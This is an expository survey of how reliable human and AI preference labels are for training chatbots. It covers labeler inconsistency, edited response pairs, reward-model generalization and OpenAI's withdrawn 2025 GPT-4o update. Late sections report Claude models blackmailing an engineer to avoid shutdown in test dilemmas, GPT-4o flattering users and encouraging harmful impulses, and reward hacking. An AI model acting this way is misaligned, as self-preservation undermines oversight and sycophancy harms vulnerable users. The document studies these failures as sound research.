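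The result may not carry over to human labelers, because an AI judge supplied all the labels. About two-thirds of the large-gap method's lead over random choice came from one test, AlpacaEval 2, which an AI judge also scores. If everyone agrees on the pairs with large gaps, those pairs can't settle a disagreement about values, just as the ordinary train cases couldn't.

Other evidence suggests that careful selection may not be worth the effort. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues picked the prompts on which a chatbot's output was most uncertain, then the pairs of replies with the largest predicted gap. This method rarely beat choosing pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The method did keep one fragile model from losing its general abilities. The chatbots were small, and AI judges again supplied the labels.

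The two studies seem to disagree about large gaps, possibly because Oh and colleagues had few of them in their data. They compared replies from the single chatbot they were training, while Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's reply with a weak model's.

### Whether people answer informative questions worse

The most direct evidence comes from market research. Louviere, Islam and colleagues ran 44 choice experiments on two kinds of product (*Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, 2008). They varied the questions' statistical efficiency, which is how precisely the answers would reveal people's preferences if people answered every set of questions equally well. As efficiency rose, people answered less consistently, regardless of how many attributes the products had.

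Less consistent answers can still be useful if the questions are informative enough. *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* reports that efficient questions made people more likely to take shortcuts, especially those who could not read. But the efficient questions' advantage over conventional ones grew when the researchers accounted for attributes that people had ignored.

There is less evidence about chatbot replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One reply in each pair drew on facts about the person. Ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same reply in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction, but with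 so few people it could easily be due to chance. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the "much better" pairs.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that standard training treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. Their method keeps contested pairs but gives them less weight when reliable labelers disagree. Even an evenly split pair keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one. A developer who combined this method with a search for near ties would pay labelers for the hardest judgments and then give those judgments less weight.

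It is also difficult to tell a near tie from a confusing question. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the chance of preferring A as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB) / q))

where q measures how noisy people's answers to that prompt are. A gap of 0.4 with a q of 1 predicts a 60–40 split, and so does a gap of 2 with a q of 5. In the first case the replies are nearly equal, and in the second one is much better but people have trouble seeing it. Choices alone can't distinguish the two, so an algorithm that seeks evenly split pairs will collect both.

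Asking more people helps if their errors differ. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), methods that asked several people about the same text tended to beat methods that looked for the single best labeler. But every dataset had some texts that all the labelers got wrong. Nine people labeled one world news story as business and a tenth labeled it as sports, so no way of counting the votes would have produced the right answer.

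Another remedy is to send the hardest items to the best labelers. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) proposes this, noting that labelers usually make more errors on uncertain items. It works only if some labelers are more accurate than others. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated an AI's mental health replies and disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. When they rated how well the replies handled boundaries, differences between the replies explained only about 9% of the variation in scores. The rest seemed to reflect each expert's own approach more than the quality of the reply, so a developer would have to decide whose approach the chatbot should follow before it could pick the best labelers.

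## Chatbot ratings: the same labeler, the same reply, different scores

Labelers disagree with themselves as well as with each other. In one set of chatbot ratings, a person who typed "Hello" gave the same reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found this case, argue that many labels aren't preferences. They think developers should check for such labels before deciding how to combine the labels of people who disagree.

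### Answers from people with no opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964. When interviewers asked the same people the same political questions at different times, the answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many people seemed to have answered almost at random, which suggested that many answers were "non-attitudes", given by people who had no real opinion on the question. People may give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results a lot.

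An unstable answer doesn't prove that someone has no opinion, because a vague question can draw different answers from a person with firm views. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four classes:

| Class | What happened | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The labeler has no preference but must enter a score | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The labeler forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the rating with caution |
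| Measurement artifact | The labeler misreads the reply or the scale | Fix the task or screen the labelers |
| Genuine preference | The score reflects a real view, though perhaps a weak one | Train on it |

They propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. A developer can repeat an item, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask about several items that involve the same value. Scores that change on repetition suggest a non-attitude, and scores that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. A labeler whose choices depend on the order may be taking shortcuts. Their experiments tested repetition and wording but not order.

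### Two sets of ratings

Most preference datasets don't allow such tests, because the same person rarely rates the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets that allow them, at least to some extent.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people and collected 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. People chose their own topics, but two-thirds of the conversations were meant to be about their values or something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message. The model whose reply scored highest then continued the conversation, giving two replies to each later message. People rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The website recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show people the number. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this scale takes more thought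 than a simple choice and makes each person's scores noisier.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the US rate requests instead of replies. Each person scored 150 requests from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful and accurate AI answer would be. A language model wrote the requests, and the researchers chose them so that nearly two-thirds would be borderline.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a conflict whenever the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

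| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs in conflict | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median labeler's own conflict rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in scores | 23.7 | 16.3 |

The PluriHarms rate overstates inconsistency. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues consider one request more harmful than the other. In one such pair, one request is about how a school records grades, and the other is about what personal details it keeps on its students. In about 106 of the 240 conflicts, the labeler gave the higher score to the request that the researchers also considered more harmful. If those cases are not counted as conflicts, the rate falls to about 20%.

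The PRISM figures seem inconsistent. If 19.9% of all pairs were in conflict, the median labeler could have a conflict rate of 56.4% only if a few very consistent people supplied most of the pairs. Even then, the average difference of 23.7 points would be hard to explain, because four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, so the rest would have to differ by more than 60 on average.

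The most likely explanation is that the figures describe different sets of pairs. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues report 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% were in conflict. Comparing the different models' replies to each opening message would give about that many pairs, between 42,000 and 44,000. The PluriHarms median also seems to come from a larger set. It equals 11 out of 30, and each labeler has 30 pairs in the larger set but at most seven in the original.

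If this is right, the 56.4% mostly counts people who gave different scores to different models' replies, which is what Kirk and colleagues had asked them to do. It would be almost no evidence about whether a typical labeler is consistent.

### The 44 identical repeats

The cases in which a person scored exactly the same thing twice are better evidence, but there are few of them. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM conflicts involved identical replies, and in 44 of those the replies also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues read these 44 cases and classified them:

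- **Non-attitudes (25 cases):** these include the greeting and an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, which one person scored 89 and 15.
- **Constructed preferences (14):** one person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive.
- **Measurement artifacts (4):** a model merely repeated the user's message, and the user scored this 47 and 1.
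- **Genuine but unsettled preference (1):** a model agreed with a user's statement about people who lead insurrections, and the user scored this 63 and 85.

All 44 are in the sample because their scores conflicted. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so we can't calculate how often people contradicted themselves. Contradiction would be common if there were 60 identical repeats in total, but unusual if there were 600.

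The classes also depend on how Ghafouri and colleagues read the content. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference that would explain the scores, and they took the type of content into account. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases about opinions, values or creative tasks. This pattern follows largely from their definitions, although they take it as support for the classes. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, so the sample provides little evidence about the judgments that worry them most.

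Some of these people may not have changed their minds over time, because many of the "repeats" may have been two copies of a reply on one screen. After the opening message, PRISM users saw two replies from the same model side by side, and the two could be identical. Several of the messages are also ones that hardly anyone would type in two separate conversations, such as a thank-you for some advice about investing.

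If so, how people used the sliders might explain some of the conflicts. Some users may have moved only one slider, or felt they had to pick a winner. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. People may also have scored replies relative to the others on the screen. A plain greeting could then get 100 beside a broken reply and 10 beside a livelier one. This would make the scores unreliable as absolute ratings, but the comparisons could still be sound, and most reward models learn from comparisons.

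### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven PluriHarms pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. On these pairs, 16.7% of labelers' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| What both requests are about | Average scores | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
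| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. It's hard to think of a view about harm that would justify this.

Smaller differences in score may be more reasonable, because similar requests are not identical. One of the app requests is about how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other is for detailed steps. For a pair about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a similar reassurance as a good reason for a lower score. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and another might have decided differently.

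The averages are more informative than the individual swings. For the app, more than a fifth of labelers gave very different scores, but they erred in both directions, and the averages were only a point apart. For the reactor, the averages across about 90 people still differed by 15 points. One reactor request mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximizing power output, which may sound more like ordinary engineering. If so, the gap comes from a bias the labelers share, and adding more labelers would not remove it.

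Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people about two pairs of reworded requests. The average score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, but only two of the 15 people (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more. It is hard to see how so few people could have moved the average that far, and the survey is also too small to support firm conclusions.

### Are consistent labelers stricter?

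Inconsistency would matter more if it pushed the results in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues think it does, because the more consistent PluriHarms labelers gave higher harm scores. They measured consistency by grouping the requests into topics and calculating, for each labeler and topic:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the labeler's scores within the topic / average variance of random sets of the labeler's scores

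A ratio of 1 means the person's scores on a topic are no more alike than their scores on requests picked at random. Most labelers had average ratios below 1, so their ratings weren't random. The half of labelers with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a labeler's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

However, this ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves, because Li and colleagues deliberately included requests ranging from harmless to dangerous. A labeler who gives 5 to a question about how background checks for gun buyers work and 95 to a request for help smuggling guns is judging sensibly, but has a high variance on guns. A labeler who gives 90 to anything that mentions guns looks very consistent by this measure.

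The scale's upper limit could also produce part of the link. Suppose a lenient labeler scores three serious requests 60, 75 and 90, which gives a variance of 150. A stricter labeler sees the same differences but would score each request 30 points higher. Because the scale stops at 100, the stricter labeler's scores are 90, 100 and 100, and the variance falls to 22.

Dividing by the variance of the labeler's other scores only partly corrects for this. The ceiling compresses scores on serious topics more than on mild ones, so a strict labeler's ratio will tend to fall on serious topics and rise on mild ones. If enough topics are serious, strict labelers will look more consistent on average even if they aren't. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a test for this, but they could check whether the link also appears on topics where most scores are near the middle of the scale.

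They also report that for 18.6% of requests, removing the inconsistent labelers reverses the majority's verdict on whether the request is harmful. Their appendix implies a lower figure. They simulated panels of five labelers, counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of labelers changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two.

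Removing 50 of 100 labelers at random would reverse about 4% of majority verdicts if the share of people who call a request harmful were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and more if many requests were borderline. The other changes probably happened because the remaining labelers were stricter, so developers have good reason to care about which labelers they keep. But this doesn't show that the stricter verdicts are better.

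### Does it matter for training?

Developers could reply that they already have statistical models that estimate how reliable each labeler is and give less weight to those who seem to guess. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the four classes need different treatments, which a single noise model can't provide. This is less convincing for non-attitudes, which they themselves advise excluding or giving less weight. It is more convincing for the reactor requests, because labelers shared a reaction to the wording, which a model that looks for unreliable individuals would not detect.

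Random errors also average out over many labels, as they did for the app requests. Developers rarely have 90 ratings of the same item, but a reward model can combine ratings of many similar items.

Labels are probably more reliable when one reply is clearly better, just as answers were more reliable for the uncontroversial kidney pairs, but labelers have to be able to see the difference. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked a sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims, nine of which had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes.

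There is also direct evidence that harm ratings contain information about the people who gave them. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a labeler's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it saw the group's average scores instead. If the ratings were mostly non-attitudes, a person's earlier scores wouldn't help predict later ones. Some of the improvement may come from learning how strict each person is rather than what they value.

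Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting labels would produce better reward models. As a cheap first step, they recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between repeats. In their example, 500 extra ratings add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Developers who did this would also learn how often people give matching scores to repeated items, which they can't learn from the 44 PRISM cases.

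### Consistent people who mean different things

Repeating items will not reveal labelers who each read a question in their own way, like the one who always takes "helpful" to mean informative. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found signs of such differences when they analyzed what the 1,500 PRISM participants had written about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most popular request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Most people who asked for it simply used words such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who said more had different things in mind:

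- Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let users make up their own minds.
- Others wanted it to rely on experts or reputable sources.
- A smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking.
- Some wanted facts even if they were unpopular, and objected to censorship or political correctness.

Suppose a chatbot answers a medical question by giving only the official advice. A labeler who equates truth with expert opinion might always score its truthfulness at 90, while one who wants to hear all sides might always give it 40. Both would pass any retest, but their average of 65 would reflect neither view. One PRISM user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and regarded the accurate replies as propaganda.

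Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call some of these ideas of truth potentially incompatible. That may overstate the conflict for many participants, who wrote about 40 words each and probably mentioned whatever came to mind first. Someone who asks for reliable sources may also want to hear several sides. But people's general statements do seem to predict their particular ratings poorly. Kirk and colleagues asked people how important qualities such as factuality were to them, and later why they had preferred a particular reply. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated.

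Ghafouri and colleagues say a developer might personalize the chatbot if scores differ because people value different things, but should fix the question if people merely read it differently. This distinction is hard to apply to truthfulness, because someone's idea of truth may be one of their values. It is easier to apply to a vague word such as "helpful", which a developer can replace with separate questions about whether a reply is accurate, complete and clearly written. Developers can also interview labelers about how they understand a question, or look for items on which groups that otherwise answer alike give different scores.

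Researchers who study these differences can't entirely avoid them either. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study, a second person independently coded a tenth of the PRISM answers and agreed only moderately with the first coder (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Much of the disagreement seemed to come from stable differences in how the two coders understood particular categories, including helpfulness.

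## Edited and machine-written response pairs

Developers can partly avoid guessing how labelers read a question by comparing replies that differ in only one feature, such as flattery. Language models can write response pairs by the thousand, and developers use several methods:

- **Replies from other models:** the developer sends one prompt to several models and pairs up their answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, drew on 20 models to build a test for reward models.
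- **Deliberately worsened replies:** *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes cutting texts short, shuffling them, or attaching a text that belongs to another prompt. Malik and colleagues also told models to slip subtle factual errors into their answers.
- **Edited replies:** a model rewrites a finished reply to change one feature, such as its length.

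When developers deliberately make a reply worse, they often don't need a labeler, because they already know which version is meant to be the worse one. With other edits, it is usually less obvious whether the reply got better or worse.

### Five edits

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether people and reward models react the same way to edits. They studied five features of chatbot writing: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They gathered 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from real chatbot users. For flattery, the researchers generated questions containing an opinion that a response could agree with, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

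GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions and left out the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would show up in both.

For four features, three crowd workers judged each pair and the majority decided. The vagueness questions were too technical for them, so three researchers judged those pairs. That makes vagueness the weakest comparison, since the researchers already regarded a preference for vague answers to scientific questions as a "clear flaw".

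The table compares these majorities with the average of four reward models:

| Feature added | People chose the edited reply | Reward models chose it | Reward models contradicted the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | about 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly less often than people | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | much less often than reward models | about 61% | over 50% |

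The reward models' choices about jargon had no visible connection with people's. If people choose jargon 20.9% of the time and reward models independently choose it 47.5% of the time, they will disagree on 0.209 × 0.525 + 0.791 × 0.475, or 48.5%, of pairs. The actual disagreement rate was higher.

Reward models did not overvalue flattery, but three chatbots acting as judges did. They chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time.

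The human results for flattery are shaky, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so three people tossing coins would average 75%, or about 71% if they also called ties at random. The score was 74.1% for flattery and 71.9% for length. People leaned clearly against the longer replies overall, but the majorities split about evenly on flattery, so the flattery votes look much like guesses. Some people may like flattery while others dislike it, and many may have missed it, because the instructions told GPT-4o not to be "over the top".

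### Does a feature count for more on its own?

The same features had different effects in ordinary pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one reply was a list, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with about 90% in the edited pairs. When only one reply contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the edited pairs.

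The researchers suggest that a feature is easier to notice when nothing else differs. That could explain why the preference for lists was stronger, but it doesn't easily explain why the preference for jargon reversed. Perhaps jargon in an ordinary reply often comes with expertise, and labelers preferred the expertise. Adding jargon to a plain answer about exercise makes it harder to read without making it any more expert. If so, both figures could be accurate measures of different things. The labelers and questions also differed.

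Length shows the same problem. GPT-4o was told to make the reply longer and change nothing else, which invites padding, and people mostly rejected the result. Lawyers in *JudgmentBench* reacted differently to longer legal documents. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers chose the better answer 66.9% of the time, about 17 points above chance. The better answers were usually longer, so some of the lawyers returned to judge 300 pairs in which a new version of the weaker answer was the longer one. About 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. The remaining 6 points or so imply that the better answer would win only about 56% of the time at equal length.

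This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Length may also be part of an answer's quality, since a thorough legal analysis has to cover unlikely cases. Length is hardly an issue in many ordinary chatbot pairs. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

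People can also notice a feature without caring about it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read replies while comparing them, includes a question about flavorings for beef patties. The labeler focused on one reply's odd remark that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" but still chose that reply.

The evidence on flattery depends on what researchers count as flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that labelers in three datasets did not generally prefer the more agreeable reply. In one dataset, which offered four replies at a time, labelers chose the single most agreeable reply only 5.3% of the time, partly because replies could tie. But in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), people preferred replies rewritten to engage more openly with the other person's view, even after the researchers adjusted for length. If an edit adds both courtesy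 and agreement, we can't tell which one people liked.

### When every label is right

Even sincere labels don't guarantee a good reward model, because the model also has to score replies unlike any that labelers judged. Suppose users who are panicking about a presentation care only about how many useful tips a reply contains. Labelers know this and always choose correctly, but in all the replies they label, each tip happens to take 20 words.

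The reward model can't tell whether labelers are counting tips or words. Suppose it relies on both equally:

score = 0.5 × tips + 0.5 × (words / 20)

| Reply | Tips | Words | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled, better | 4 | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Labeled, worse | 2 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| New, concise | 3 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| New, padded | 1 | 120 | 1 | 3.5 |

The reward model ranks every labeled pair correctly and would also pass a test on new pairs of the same kind. But it scores the padded reply above the concise one, so training will push the chatbot toward padding. Collecting more labels like these or reweighting them won't help, because the reply with more tips is also the longer one in every pair.

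The opposite failure is also possible, since a reward model can predict new votes perfectly and still reproduce a bias that labelers share, such as picking the more assured reply. The labels may not match what labelers value, and, separately, the reward model's scores may not hold for the replies it scores later. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, calls the second problem a generalization gap and notes that the harder developers train against a reward model, the more the chatbot may produce replies unlike the labeled ones.

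An edited pair can fill the gap in this example by showing labelers the same three tips in 60 words and in 120. Their answers will show that the extra words are worth nothing, but only if people judge the pair by the standards they would apply to ordinary replies. The jargon results suggest that they may not.

### Correcting one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited pairs to correct their reward models. They took training pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing reply, and kept the original winner labeled as better. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary pairs.

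On average, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test barely changed. Disagreement fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, the only two changes clearly larger than chance. It fell by 3 points for length and rose by 4 for flattery and 5 for lists.

The method assumes that adding the feature never improves a reply. This assumption is doubtful for lists, which people preferred about 90% of the time. Even the success with jargon is limited. The corrected reward models chose jargon about as rarely as people did, but disagreed with them on at least a third of pairs, about the rate we'd expect if their choices were independent. A rule that always chose the plainer reply would have disagreed with people on only 20.9%.

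Correcting one feature can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for length. With the largest penalty, the average reply fell from 204 tokens (short pieces of text) to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. This is probably because hedging makes replies longer and reward models already tend to favor confident answers.

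Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of replies can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know the true value of every reply. The same corrected reward model can have either effect, depending on which chatbot it trains. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to rule out a new bias. They propose using the corrected reward model to train a chatbot or select replies, then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the resulting replies.

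### Pairs from the model in training

If unfamiliar replies are the problem, an obvious solution is to label replies from the chatbot being trained. Early RLHF projects did this in rounds, collecting new labels as the chatbot changed. Many developers later switched to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on a fixed set of pairs without a separate reward model. Researchers then returned to training in rounds by having the chatbot write new pairs between rounds of DPO.

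*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's own response pairs with pairs from other models. The figures are changes in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in percentage points. The second round starts from the model trained on other models' pairs in the first round.

| Model in training | Round 1, others' pairs | Round 1, own pairs | Round 2, others' pairs | Round 2, own pairs |
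|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

Llama-3 gained about three times as much from its own pairs. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own pairs at first, but four times as much in the second round. Sun and colleagues propose that a weak model first needs varied examples from elsewhere, and that its own replies become more useful once it has improved. This fits the results for Llama-3, which had already been trained extensively, and Zephyr, which had not. Phi-2 hardly improved in any condition, so its results are less informative.

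*CroCo* (2026) found a similar advantage for a model's own replies in work on several languages. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from pairs written by another model, and often gained nothing, while its own pairs helped in most settings. *CroCo* attributes this to the pairs' source rather than their quality, but the other model was only a third as large, so quality may have mattered too. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a plausible reason for the advantage. Some errors occur only when a model continues its own text, and pairs from elsewhere may never contain them.

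Sun and colleagues' experiments tested only the effect of where the replies came from, because another AI model labeled every pair. None of this evidence shows that people judge a model's own replies more accurately.

### Testing reward models on unfamiliar replies

Most tests of reward models use fixed replies. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct reply out of four. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of replies.

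Picking the right reply from four is harder than picking it from two, so that drop doesn't show that reward models fail on new questions. A reward model that scores the right reply above any single wrong one 90% of the time will score it above all three wrong ones only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time if its errors are independent. The format alone could therefore account for most of the drop.

Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, test scores closely tracked how well each model picked the best of 16 finished replies (a correlation of 0.87), but predicted training results much less well. Among 17 reward models used to train a chatbot, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some high scorers did badly because they came from a different family of models than the chatbot or had learned from different prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier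 found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse chatbots.

Recent results differ on how early in training a reward stops tracking quality. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned from rubric scores on medical questions and was tested on a separate, harder medical set. An independent measure of quality rose to 31% by step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the model's training score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, quality fell 22 points from its peak.

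*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted an AI judge on answers from four models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the fifth model's true accuracy. This is good evidence that a reward can work on answers it wasn't adjusted for. But the questions had an answer key, and the medical run also showed no problem at step 100.

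### Training on somebody else's dilemma

The most detailed recent evidence on what carries over to new situations comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. These are the average rates of misbehavior on three such tests:

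| Training material | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that reason more about ethics | about 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The training data in the last row had a twenty-eighth as much text as the data in the row above it. It was also less like the test, because the user had to make the decision and the AI only gave advice. Still, the model trained on this advice did best in separate automated audits, while training on dilemmas like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior in those audits.

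Training on advice unlike the test wasn't enough by itself. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

In another experiment, training on stories of AIs behaving well and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped a little, even though the tools were useless for the task.

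Kutasov and colleagues don't fully know why these methods work, and they tested them in a limited set of situations. Their experiments also test how models generalize, not whether labelers are sincere. Claude wrote and revised the advice, and nobody had to compare two replies to produce it. The researchers did use the reward model from their own RLHF training to choose which of the roughly 10,000 examples to keep, but the results were even worse than the 15% in the table. They think the reward model was poorly calibrated for such dilemmas.

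A companion study, *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that the same training examples can teach different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models adopted different values in new situations, much as a reward model could learn to count either tips or words if every tip it has seen is 20 words long.

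## Ratings from real use: the GPT-4o update and judgments after the outcome

Developers who distrust artificial comparisons can use ratings from real conversations instead. ChatGPT users, for example, can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. These ratings avoid two problems with invented response pairs, because the prompts come from actual use and the rater is the person who needed help, not a labeler imagining that need. In April 2025 OpenAI added such ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days.

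### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether replies are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

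Each change had looked beneficial by itself. To see how that can happen, suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the scores 0.4 points in the flattering reply's favor. The honest reply still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but scores 0.2 points lower after all three.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the evaluation and A/B test results were good.

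OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Bloomberg, as cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, reported that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

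OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try new versions early. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

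How much the clicks contributed to the problem is uncertain. The first account says OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback. The second says only that each of the changes may have contributed. Neither describes retraining the model without the clicks, which would have been the obvious way to measure their effect. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, still thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

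Real use also exposed the problem, which OpenAI's own evaluations had missed. The company recognized it after two days of monitoring how people used the new version and what they said about it.

### What a thumbs-up leaves out

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how a user feels on reading a reply. A panicking user can tell right away whether advice is comforting, but not whether it will help the next day. If a chatbot tells someone they were right to shout at a colleague, they may click thumbs-up before they know how the colleague will respond.

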